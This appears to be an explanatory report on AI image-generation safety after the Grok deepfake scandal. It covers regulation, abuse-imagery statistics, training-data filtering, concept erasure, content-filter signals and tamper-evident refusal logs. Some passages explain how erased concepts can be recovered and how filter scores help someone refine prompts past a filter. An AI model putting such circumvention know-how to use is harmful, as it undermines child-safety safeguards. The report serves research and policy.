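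Some of the requests were public because users made them in replies. Bouchaud's 50,000 posts included thousands of requests for images, and a researcher could in principle have matched each one with Grok's answer. This would have shown how many public requests led to no picture, but not why. A filter might have blocked the request, the model might have declined it, the user might have reached a limit on free images, or somebody might have deleted the picture before the researcher looked.

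The app and website were even harder to study. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. But researchers could see only conversations that had become accessible, perhaps because users had shared them. People may share sexual pictures more often than ordinary ones, so private use may have been quite different.

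Counts of published images also leave out any that X removed before the sample was taken. X doesn't seem to have removed images very fast. According to Oregon's Department of Justice, nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH identified were still public a week or more later.

The number of reports to NCMEC is a poor measure of how well the filters worked. Oregon's complaint says that reports from xAI and X rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. But a company files more reports both when there is more abuse and when it gets better at detecting it. The figures also include suspected exploitation across X that may have had nothing to do with Grok. According to the complaint, fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI submitted from 2025 onward initially had enough information for investigators to act on.

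Researchers have had trouble getting even the public data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching such images. In 2023, Musk sued CCDH for collecting data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. Some proposals to log every refusal now cite the Grok case in support.

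### Investigations and lawsuits by December 2026

Regulators can demand records that researchers can't get. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 and has used its formal powers to gather what it calls an extensive amount of information. On 3 February it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). The investigation therefore covers Grok on X, where X had already tightened its restrictions, but apparently not Grok's separate app and website.

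Ofcom also announced that its own researchers would test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts that Ofcom controlled. Like Reuters' reporters, they would know every request they had made, so they could calculate how often Grok produced a forbidden image.

In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to focus on illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images and CSAM, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It did this because X had fixed the other problem Ofcom had found, that some accounts without a verified age could still reach pornography. Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued provisional findings, but it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

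The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, opened a separate investigation, as the law firm CMS notes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* The investigation appears to have had no outcome by early December.

On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's investigation into X was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle published her article. She points out that large platforms in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, and that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports so far. In one of them, X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The Commission could check that rating against the preserved documents and data from that time. The order will expire within weeks unless the Commission extends it again.

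In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. The City of Baltimore filed a consumer protection suit in March. Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok on 23 November, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Virginia and Oregon are both suing under consumer protection law, so their cases depend heavily on what the companies told the public about their safeguards. Virginia argues that X's January announcement was misleading because users could still make non-consensual sexualised images through the app and website. It is seeking $2,500 per wilful violation. Oregon is claiming more than $1 million in total and also wants a permanent injunction and a jury trial.

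People who appear in the images have also sued. Three teenagers sued in Tennessee; abusers had used school photographs of one of them. Other plaintiffs say Grok made naked images from photographs taken when they were children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). In documents for its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks from Grok at the equivalent of more than €460 million, Clubic reports.

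Meanwhile, xAI sued one of its own users in July, accusing the person of using Grok to make CSAM. By late November it had brought at least three such cases in federal courts. SpaceXSI says it also acts against accounts and notifies the police.

The Virginia and Oregon cases were less than two weeks old in early December, and their claims remain allegations. If the cases reach discovery, when each side must hand over documents, the states can ask when the classifiers began to run, what rules they applied and how many requests they stopped. The company can answer the last question only if it kept records of those requests.

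## What can a provider's filter not reach?

xAI could restrict Grok in January because Grok ran on computers that xAI controlled. The software that runs a generator has to send each request or picture to the filter and obey its verdict. If somebody else runs the generator, that person decides whether this happens.

A provider can filter requests to a model only where it runs the model itself. A company that offers an open-weight model on its own website can filter every request, just as OpenAI does. But anyone can also run the same files at home, where the developer sees no requests and has no account to suspend. Stable Diffusion's optional safety checker protected users from accidental nudity, but those who wanted nude images could turn it off.

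Offenders seem to understand the difference between open-source models and cloud services. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that finds abuse material online and gets it removed, calls open-source models offenders' "tool of choice" in *Harm without limits* (2026). Its analysts saw users of dark web forums advise each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, because the company could trace them. Some forums banned people who tried to use such services. This evidence comes from committed offenders, so we can infer little from it about which tools a teenager with a phone would use.

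Better filters on commercial services may therefore push some abuse elsewhere, but probably not all of it. Open-weight generators had been available for more than three years when people flooded Grok's public account with requests for sexualised edits, and many of those people had presumably never bothered to install one.

### Services built to undress people

Some websites and apps exist mainly for nudification. Their operators control the computers and could add a filter, but it would block the images they sell. The EU has banned such tools since 2 December 2026.

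Nudification services require no technical skill, so their users include children. In a UK Safer Internet Centre survey cited by the IWF, 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. In 2025, the publication Indicator studied 85 nudification sites and estimated that they had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year.

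In February 2026, the IWF, NCMEC and other child-protection groups called on governments everywhere to ban these tools. They argue that a service that is legal in one country can harm children in all the others.

### What the counts of abuse imagery measure

The IWF and NCMEC publish the best-known figures on AI-generated abuse imagery, but they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Latest figure | Does it identify the tools? |
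|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | Still images that its analysts judged illegal | 6,310 in January–June 2026 | No |
| NCMEC | Reports with some link to generative AI | More than 400,000 in 2025 | No |
| Report Remove, a British service for children | Reports from children who believe a sexual image of them is fake | 420 in January–June 2026 | No, and some images may not involve AI |

The IWF counted 40% more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in six months of 2026 than the 4,512 it counted in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The count excludes videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Images and videos together rose 14% to 8,029 in 2025, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse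 reaches record high* (2026), which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, which makes the 2026 increase look steeper. The pace in 2026 is still about 1.8 times that of 2024.

These are counts of images, not children. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets showing the same child. The IWF also can't see what people keep on their own devices or share through encrypted networks, so its count is a minimum.

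NCMEC counts reports from companies and the public. In its *Generative AI (GAI)*, about half of the 2025 reports, more than 200,000, contain too little information to show how anyone used AI. Another 145,000 or more concern people who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt. More than 30,000 concern people who uploaded a file and used text prompts to try to generate abuse material, and more than 7,000 concern people who generated or possessed it. A company can report an upload or a prompt only if it sees one, so these counts mostly describe services that look for abuse. Somebody who runs a model at home won't appear in them unless the material turns up elsewhere.

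The published totals also conflict. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gave 440,419 reports for the first half of 2025, and hejnu.ug's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* gives 1.5 million for the full year. The categories on NCMEC's current page add up to only about 400,000 for the year, which is less than its earlier figure for the first six months. NCMEC must have changed what it counts, but the page doesn't explain how. Growth rates based on these totals are unreliable.

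None of these counts shows what share of the images came from open-weight models, nudification services or filtered products. An image file sometimes records the software that made it, but the IWF says people can remove that record. In January 2026, its analysts found 16 images that an offender claimed to have made with Grok Imagine. Three were illegal under British law, and the IWF couldn't verify where any of them came from. Companies often don't record that AI was involved. NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies had labelled just over 11,000.

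### Removing material before training

Users can leave out a filter, so a developer might try to release a model that can't make the forbidden images. The first step would be to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the training data. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion captioned image links used to train Stable Diffusion, contained 3,226 entries suspected of linking to CSAM. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

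LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it and in August 2024 published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF and other organisations. The models were harder to correct. Thiel had recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway removed its copy from the model-hosting site Hugging Face the same month, but other people's copies remained in circulation. The problem also extended beyond LAION, since NCMEC received more than 12,000 reports in 2025 of CSAM that companies had found in training data.

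Removing every abuse image from the training data would still not be enough, because image generators can combine things they learned separately. A model that has seen astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut on a horse, even if no training picture showed one. It learns how each word affects a picture and applies several of these effects at once. In the same way, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse imagery without having seen any.

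A developer therefore has to remove at least one of the two ingredients. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed images that a classifier had scored as highly sexual, but researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit pictures. OpenAI researchers removed all pictures of people from a training set, and the resulting model couldn't draw people. Such a model is safer, but few customers would want it. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn and its partner All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any training set that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

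Creţu, Kireev, Troncoso and colleagues tested that approach in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, comparing more than 20 detection methods. One method found 94% of the pictures of children but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Almost two-thirds of the pictures it flagged in the test set contained no child, and removing such pictures from the training data can make the model worse.

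They then trained image generators from scratch on two public datasets, with and without this filtering. Because the law forbids experiments with CSAM, they used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in. Like the real target, it combines a child with something the model can learn from pictures of adults. Human raters judged whether each picture showed such a child. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

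1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

The researchers measured difficulty as the smallest *n* for which this chance reaches 95%.

| Result | Smaller dataset (2.3 million images) | Larger dataset (34.3 million images) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of children left after filtering | about 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Attempts needed after filtering, with prompts from a prepared list | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed after filtering, with automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 |
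| Average apparent age without filtering | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average apparent age after filtering | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |

Filtering made the task harder, but 12 attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per attempt, and a user can make 12 attempts in minutes. If only one attempt in a million succeeded, a user would need about 3 million attempts. The filtered models also produced images of older children, perhaps because the detector missed more teenagers than toddlers, but abuse images of a 15-year-old are still CSAM.

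The protection nearly disappeared when the researchers trained the filtered models further on ordinary pictures of children. The model from the smaller dataset needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the model from the larger dataset needed no extra attempts. Filtering also made no significant difference after the researchers adapted a model to reproduce a particular child's likeness.

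Better detection wouldn't solve this problem. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried produced it. After further training, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. They conclude that filtering children out of training data gives limited protection to models that stay on a company's servers and none to open-weight models.

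### Is training-time removal worth the cost?

The best argument for removal is that the protection is part of the model. A user can't switch it off by changing a setting, and it still works on a computer with no internet connection. Someone who wants to undo it has to retrain the model, which takes more effort than typing a prompt. For a model on a company's servers, removal also reduces the number of bad pictures the filters have to catch. Creţu and colleagues tested removal without other safeguards, so they can't say how much it would add to a system with filters and account bans.

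Results from language models are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of open-weight language models. The filtering caused no measured loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted extensive further training on the kind of text that had been removed. The difference may be how much a model has to relearn. Expert biology is a large body of knowledge that is hard to collect, whereas an image model needs few pictures of children, and these are easy to find.

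Removing pictures of children from training data also changes how models draw harmless subjects. After filtering, one of the two models Creţu and colleagues tested had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and both drew older women when asked for a "mother". A less aggressive detector fixed some of these side effects but caused others. Removing sexual images instead would keep ordinary pictures of children, but "sexually explicit" is harder to define than "under 18", and a detector might also discard medical pictures and classical nudes.

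Checking billions of pictures also takes a lot of computing time. Creţu and colleagues estimate that their best methods, labelling one picture at a time, would take 10 to 476 years to label a dataset of the size used for commercial generators. A large company can divide the work among thousands of processors, but a small developer may not be able to afford that.

All these results are open to some doubt because they rely on a stand-in. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and the real ingredients may be harder or easier for a model to combine. The test models were also much smaller than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective on larger datasets, because it would miss more pictures of children.

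### Removing a concept after training

A developer can also alter a finished model, which costs far less than training a new one. Gandikota and colleagues introduced a well-known method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture appears. Let ε(*x*, *c*) be the noise it predicts in an unfinished picture *x* when the prompt is *c*, and ε(*x*) its prediction without a prompt. The difference between the two is the direction in which the words pull the picture. The method trains a copy of the model to make this prediction instead:

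ε_new(*x*, *c*) = ε(*x*) − η [ε(*x*, *c*) − ε(*x*)]

The number η sets the strength of the change. Because of the minus sign, a prompt for the erased concept now pushes the picture away from that concept.

Concept erasure changes how a model responds to certain words, but information about the concept may remain in the model. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham et al.) shows that supposedly erased concepts could be retrieved despite every erasure method tested, without altering the models. Anyone who has the model files can also retrain the model. Erasure therefore seems more useful for preventing accidental results than for stopping a determined user.

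### Hosts, app stores, payment firms and search engines

Other companies can make unfiltered tools harder to find, download or pay for. Model-hosting sites are the most directly involved, because many abusive models are customised versions of general ones and people need somewhere to share them. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women.

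A host can delete such a model from its site, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Civitai, which hosted most of the models in that study, banned models of real people in May 2025. Within about two months, the news site 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to another large host. The IWF found 202 customised abuse models on a single dark web forum in December 2025, and no legitimate company can remove those.

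App stores have more control because they review apps before publishing them and can withdraw them later, but they miss some nudification apps. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could make people in photographs appear undressed. It put their combined downloads at more than 700 million, although many users probably wanted the apps' other features. Both companies then removed some of the apps. Removals affect casual users, whom the IWF's forum evidence leaves out, but nudification websites don't need an app store.

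Payment firms can also act against websites, by refusing to process their payments. Civitai's ban came while it was losing its card processor, and the site said that prospective payment partners required the change. This pressure can restrict legal content as well. In July 2025, the games site itch.io hid its adult games, including legal ones, from search after pressure from payment processors. Payment firms can't restrict free models this way, and a nudification service can switch to cryptocurrency, though it would probably lose customers.

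Search engines can only make things harder to find. Google said in 2024 that changes to its ranking had cut exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for fakes of named people. This helps victims when fakes of them are already online, but it doesn't stop anyone from making new ones. Search engines could also demote nudification services, but this would mainly affect people who don't yet know a service by name.

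These companies could better decide where to act first if the IWF and NCMEC could identify the tools used to make the images they count. Police and hotlines could record the tool whenever a seized device or a company's report reveals it. Even a partial record would show whether most of the harm to children comes from customised models, which hosts can remove, or from commercial nudification services, which depend on app stores and card payments.

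## How can anyone tell that a filter has acted?

People outside a provider can't watch its filters work. They depend on activation signals, meaning anything a user, developer or auditor can observe that shows a filter acted. A user usually gets only a short message, but an app's developer gets more information because the provider's programming interface returns labelled fields, some of which report on the filters.

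Microsoft's Azure cloud, Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock all return such fields. Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs models from several companies. OpenAI's free moderation model scores whatever a developer submits, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker returns a flag to whoever runs the software.

| Signal | Category | Severity or score | Layer | Filter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
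| Azure annotations | Yes | Four severity levels | Yes | Not in Microsoft's sample reply |
| Google's text filters | Yes | Scores for probability and severity | Yes | Tied to the model's version |
| Google's image codes | Yes | No | Usually | No |
| Bedrock trace | Yes | Four confidence levels | Yes | Version of the developer's settings |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Yes | Score | The developer chooses what to check | In the model's name |
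| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | No | No | Finished image only | No |

### What developers receive

If Azure's filter rejects a text prompt, the request fails with HTTP status 400, a general web code for a bad request. If the filter stops the answer instead, the "finish reason" field, which records why the model stopped, is set to "content_filter", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Azure also returns annotations, described in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, that rate the prompt and the answer separately in each of Azure's four harm categories and record whether the filter blocked anything.

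Azure returns annotations for allowed requests too. A rating of "safe" is evidence that the filter examined the item and passed it, which a normal answer alone can't show. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with a status of 200 (the code for success) and an ordinary finish reason. The only notice is the error message "The contents are not filtered" among the filter results, which a developer who checks only the finish reason will miss.

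For images, Azure's signal is less precise. Microsoft documents one error code, "contentFilter", for both a rejected prompt and a rejected picture. Only the wording of the error message distinguishes them, so counting codes doesn't show how many prompts and how many pictures the filters blocked.

Google's text filters return more detail. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* shows a sample reply in which the filter blocked an answer as dangerous, with a probability score of about 0.95 and a severity score of about 0.43. Google doesn't update these adjustable filters for a model it has already released, so the model's version also identifies the filter's version. But these filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and a filter that is off returns no ratings. Separate filters for CSAM and personal data stay on, and developers can't adjust them.

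Google Cloud lists eight-digit support codes that a reply to an image request may include. Code 90789179 means the filter found sexual content in the prompt, and 63429089 means it found sexual content in the finished image. The codes don't show how severe the content was, and some are easy to misread. One covers both celebrities and children, in prompts as well as pictures. The codes for "Child" can mean only that the app's settings don't allow pictures of children, so they are not evidence that the user sought abuse material.

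On Bedrock, a reply has the stop reason "guardrail_intervened" if a filter acted. The developer can also request a trace, a record of what the filters found. According to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*, the trace can include the category, the filter's confidence, its strength setting and the action it took. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* also lists the guardrail's identifier and version. The version refers to settings the developer saved, so it might not change if AWS updated the underlying classifier.

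The trace can also show how much the filter examined. In a sample from AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the filter checked 39 of 72 characters, because developers can choose which part of a message to check. The sample also records zero tokens, the units of text that a model processes, which indicates that the filter blocked the message before the model processed any text. Image checks are off until the developer enables them, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, so a Bedrock app that reports no interventions on images may never have checked them.

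Counting stop reasons alone can overstate how much Bedrock blocks. A filter for personal data may replace a name with a placeholder and deliver the rest of the answer, but the stop reason is the same as for a block. Only the trace shows whether the filter masked or blocked the text, and it contains the original name. AWS therefore warns developers not to store traces with ordinary replies. AWS's *Create your guardrail* notes that blocked material also appears as plain text in Bedrock's usage logs if the customer has enabled them.

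OpenAI's moderation model has a release date in its name, so a developer can record which version produced a score. But a high score for sexual content in a picture doesn't show what happened inside ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's own monitor may have used different rules or a different threshold.

Stable Diffusion's checker gives the least detail. In Diffusers, a widely used software library for running the model, it replaces a flagged picture with a black one and returns a true-or-false value for each picture. This value helps distinguish a filtered picture from a black one caused by a numerical fault in the generator, but it doesn't identify which concept the picture resembled. Some hosted services have used a similar flag. OctoAI's *Trust & Safety API responses* describes a service that withheld the picture and returned "removed_for_safety" with the value "true".

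### One blocked picture, seen from three places

Suppose a nurse uses an app built on Google's image model to draw a breast self-examination for a leaflet. The prompt passes, but the image layer wrongly blocks the finished drawing. In this table, the developer's column uses fields and codes that Google documents, while the user's message and the provider's log are invented.

| | User | Developer | Provider's log |
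|---|---|---|---|
| Result | "We couldn't make this picture." | No image; finish reason "IMAGE_SAFETY" | Image layer blocked the drawing |
| Category | Not shown | Sexual (code 63429089) | Sexual |
| Prompt check | Not shown | No block reported | Passed, score 0.22 |
| Image check | Not shown | Blocked (same code) | Blocked, score 0.84, threshold 0.80 |
| Versions | Not shown | Model version | Model, classifier and policy versions |
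| Identifier | Not shown | Response number | Response number, account and time |
| Later review | Not shown | Not shown | Reviewer marked the block as a mistake |

The developer could tell the nurse that the filter had classified the drawing as sexual, but the interface doesn't require the app to do so. On Bedrock, developers write the message users see after a block. The wording of an apology is therefore poor evidence of which filter acted, or whether one did.

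The provider could also use the log to work out why the block happened. A score of 0.84 against a threshold of 0.80 suggests a borderline case, which the provider might fix by adding medical drawings to the classifier's training data. The developer would have received the same code if the score had been 0.99.

### Outcomes that look alike

A user may not be able to tell whether a filter blocked the output, the model refused, or the system provided a safer substitute. Technical faults and rewritten prompts make the cause even harder to identify. Even developers can't always tell which of these happened from the response fields they receive.

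When Google's image model itself declines a request, the finish reason is "STOP", the same as for a successful answer, so the developer has to infer the refusal from the text that arrives in place of a picture. Some of Google's other finish reasons are vague. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* defines "NO_IMAGE" to mean that the model should have produced an image but didn't, which could describe either a refusal or a malfunction. "OTHER" can mean that a prompt contains harmful content or that there is a problem with its language.

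Gemini returned the finish reason "OTHER", with no explanation, when a developer sent it a picture of a product order, according to the forum thread *Gemini-2.5-flash returning finishReason*. The request worked when the developer removed the picture or painted over the names and addresses in it. A reply, apparently from Google's staff, attributed the block to a fixed filter on personal data. Google has a specific finish reason for sensitive personal data, so if the reply was right, the system returned "OTHER" even though a more precise label was available.

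Azure's errors can be just as unhelpful. Microsoft tells developers that the error response will indicate which category triggered the filter. But *Does no one care about these absurd content restriction policies?*, a post on Microsoft's forum, describes a request for a basic stick figure that returned a content-filter error with all four categories rated "safe". Apoorv Circus (2024), in *DALL-E 3 Error*, reported a similar problem with a request for two cartoon characters fighting. That error listed only a check for attempts to get around the safeguards, and the check had found nothing. Perhaps another filter blocked both requests and the errors left it out. Two complaints can't show how common such omissions are.

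The stick-figure error also included a "revised prompt", because the system had rewritten the user's request. An older version of Microsoft's image documentation shows the same field in successful replies, where it holds the prompt the generator used. Comparing this prompt with the original request can reveal a change the user would otherwise never know about. It doesn't prove that safety was the reason, since image systems also rewrite prompts to add detail.

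A safe substitute is harder to detect, because the reply can look like any other successful reply. A tester has to compare the picture with the request, and may still be unable to tell whether the picture was changed for safety or the model misinterpreted the request.

Even status codes differ between companies. Azure returns an error for a blocked text prompt, but according to an answer in the forum thread *FinishReason*, Google's interface returned status 200 and put the reason inside the reply. A developer who compared the two services by counting failed requests would miss Google's blocks.

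Because of this ambiguity, testers may have to report a range. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests and 40 produce no picture. Of those 40, 18 return a clear filter code, 12 return a written refusal from the model, 6 give the reason "OTHER" and 4 are server errors. Filters blocked at least 18 requests and perhaps as many as 24, depending on the cause of the six marked "OTHER". Reporting that "the filter blocked 40%" would wrongly include the model's refusals and the server errors.

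### ChatGPT's warnings and pauses

In November 2026, OpenAI added a signal that applies to a whole account. Users who try to find child abuse material in ChatGPT receive the warning and 24-hour pause mentioned earlier. The warning also explains the consequences, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI developed it with advice from groups including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that the warning responds to prompts seeking material that sexualises children, so no picture has to exist.

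OpenAI announced a related measure for violence the same month. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Under the first measure, an account can be paused after one attempt.

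The child-safety warning is much clearer to the user than an ordinary apology because it identifies the problem. It also comes with a penalty, so the user is unlikely to mistake it for a server fault. But the warning alone doesn't show which check flagged the conversation or whether that check was right. OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation, which makes a mistake harder to contest. A teacher preparing a lesson on online grooming, for example, might no longer have the exact words that led to the warning, even if OpenAI kept a copy.

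The pause also makes outside testing harder. Researchers can't send hundreds of borderline requests from one account and count the warnings if the first warning ends the test for a day and later ones may close the account or lead to a police report. The same obstacle slows down offenders, which is presumably its purpose. An outside audit would need OpenAI's permission or its records.

### How much should a provider disclose?

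A specific reason helps people who did nothing wrong. The nurse could appeal if she knew that the filter had classified her drawing as sexual, and a developer who got a "Child" code could check the app's settings before suspecting a user. Auditors also need to know which layer acted and which version of the filter it used. Without the version, they can't tell whether blocks rose because the filter changed or because people's requests did.

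The same information helps people who are trying to get past the filter. If a service reveals only that it blocked a request, someone who changes the wording learns nothing until a version gets through. If it also reveals the score, a fall from 0.95 to 0.88 and then to 0.82 shows them that each change helped. Microsoft advises developers to "Modify the prompt and try again" after a text prompt is blocked, which is reasonable advice for a nurse but is also what an attacker would do.

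Withholding the reasons for a block may not protect a filter for long. Researchers worked out the secret concepts in Stable Diffusion's checker, and the developer whose product order was blocked found the cause by trial and error. Secrecy works better on a company's own servers, where the provider can limit attempts and close accounts, than in software that anyone can take apart.

Some details are riskier to disclose than others. The category and the layer are usually enough for an appeal or a basic repair, while a precise score mainly helps someone who plans to try many times to get past the filter. A provider could therefore give users the category, give developers the layer and version, and keep exact scores for its own staff and approved auditors. The weak point is the developer group, because whatever developers receive is close to public if anybody can open a developer account.

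Internet engineers are working on a similar problem with blocked websites. A DNS resolver turns a website's name into a numerical address, and courts or governments sometimes order its operator to block particular names. Users often mistake the block for a technical fault. Nottingham and Adrian (2026), in *DNS Filtering Transparency*, propose that the resolver return two short identifiers, one for a database of blocking incidents and one for the entry in it, which the browser can use to link to an explanation. Their proposal is still a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

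The draft uses identifiers instead of free text because a malicious resolver could otherwise show users its own messages and links. The browser chooses which databases to trust. An image service could adopt the same format and return a standard code that any app could turn into a plain explanation. The database entry would have to describe the rule rather than the request, since few people would want a public record of their blocked prompts. The draft allows this because an incident number doesn't have to be unique to one request. Unique numbers could also let a resolver and a database operator work together to track a person.

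Nottingham and Adrian acknowledge that their notices don't prove that the block happened for the stated reason, or that any filtering took place. A resolver also doesn't have to send a notice. The fields from Azure, Google and Bedrock have similar limits, because the developer has to trust the provider's account of what the filter did. Signed logs are one attempt to make such accounts checkable.

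## Can refusals be logged so that outsiders can trust the record?

In the nurse's case, the provider's own log held the fullest account, including the score, the threshold and the reviewer's verdict. An outsider would have little reason to trust it, because the provider wrote the log and can change it. Staff could relabel a delivered picture as blocked, delete embarrassing requests, or invent refusals to make the filter seem more active. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) makes the same objection to the logs of AI agents, programs that act on somebody's behalf. The company running the agent usually also keeps the log, so the agent's owner can't tell if entries are missing, altered or made up.

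Even an honest provider can't show a regulator that its log is genuine. Cryptography can make later changes to a record detectable, but it can't ensure that anyone creates the record.

### Hash chains, Merkle trees and receipts

Suppose a log has four records.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Request A received |
| 2 | Request A: picture generated |
| 3 | Request B received |
| 4 | Request B: refused |

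Picture A turns out to be forbidden, and the provider wants to rewrite record 2 as a refusal.

Digital signatures alone don't prevent this. The provider signs each record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Outsiders therefore can't forge records in the provider's name, and the provider can't deny signing a record that somebody else has kept. But the provider has the key, so it can sign a new version of record 2 and destroy the old one.

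A hash chain links the records. Each record gets an exact hash that also covers the hash before it:

*h_i* = SHA-256(*h*_(*i*−1) ‖ *r_i*)

SHA-256 is a common hash function, *r_i* is record number *i*, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If the provider changes record 2, then *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ all change. The provider can recalculate all three to produce a valid chain, so an outsider can detect the change only by comparing the new *h*₄ with a copy of the old one.

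Checking a chain doesn't reveal whether records are missing from its end. If the provider drops the last of four records, the first three still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a filter for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, acknowledges that its own log has this limit. The check detects edited or reordered records but accepts a log that is empty or missing its end.

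A Merkle tree allows much shorter proofs. The log's operator hashes each of the four records to get *H*₁ to *H*₄, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, is left:

*H*₁₂ = SHA-256(*H*₁ ‖ *H*₂)

*H*₃₄ = SHA-256(*H*₃ ‖ *H*₄)

root = SHA-256(*H*₁₂ ‖ *H*₃₄)

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies *H*₄ and *H*₁₂. Anyone who has record 3 can calculate *H*₃, combine it with *H*₄ to get *H*₃₄, and combine that with *H*₁₂ to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the record was in the log. The proof needs two hashes for a log of four records and only 20 for a log of a million. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof.

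The operator can also prove that a longer log still contains the old one. If the log grows from four records to eight, the operator supplies one hash that covers the four new records. Anyone who kept the old root can combine it with this hash and check that the result matches the new root. If it does, the first four records haven't changed.

A receipt is the log operator's signed proof that a record is in the log. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, describes how to check one. The verifier uses the proof to calculate a root from the record, then checks the operator's signature on that root. Once other people hold receipts and roots, the provider can't quietly rewrite an earlier record.

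### The SCITT architecture

In June 2026, the IETF published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. It describes a general design for logs that outsiders can check, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). An issuer signs a statement. A transparency service checks the signature and its own registration rules, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone relying on the statement can check the receipt without contacting the service, and an auditor with access can replay the whole log. The service has to record its registration rules in the same log, so auditors can also check whether it followed them.

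Birkholz and colleagues intended their design for software records, such as a company's signed list of the components in a program. It generalises Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Browsers can reject a certificate that has no proof of logging, but AI pictures have no equivalent check, and someone who has just obtained a forbidden picture is unlikely to report that the proof is missing.

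A receipt doesn't prove that a statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can make false statements, and can register some statements while withholding others. But if an issuer registers a false statement, it can't later remove the statement or deny having signed it.

### One attempt and one outcome

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) applies this design to image generators and other generative AI systems. Version 04 of the draft, from October 2026, defines four kinds of record. The provider must create an ATTEMPT when it receives a request, before any safety check begins. It then adds one outcome: DENY if the system refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if something broke. Each outcome includes the identifier of its ATTEMPT.

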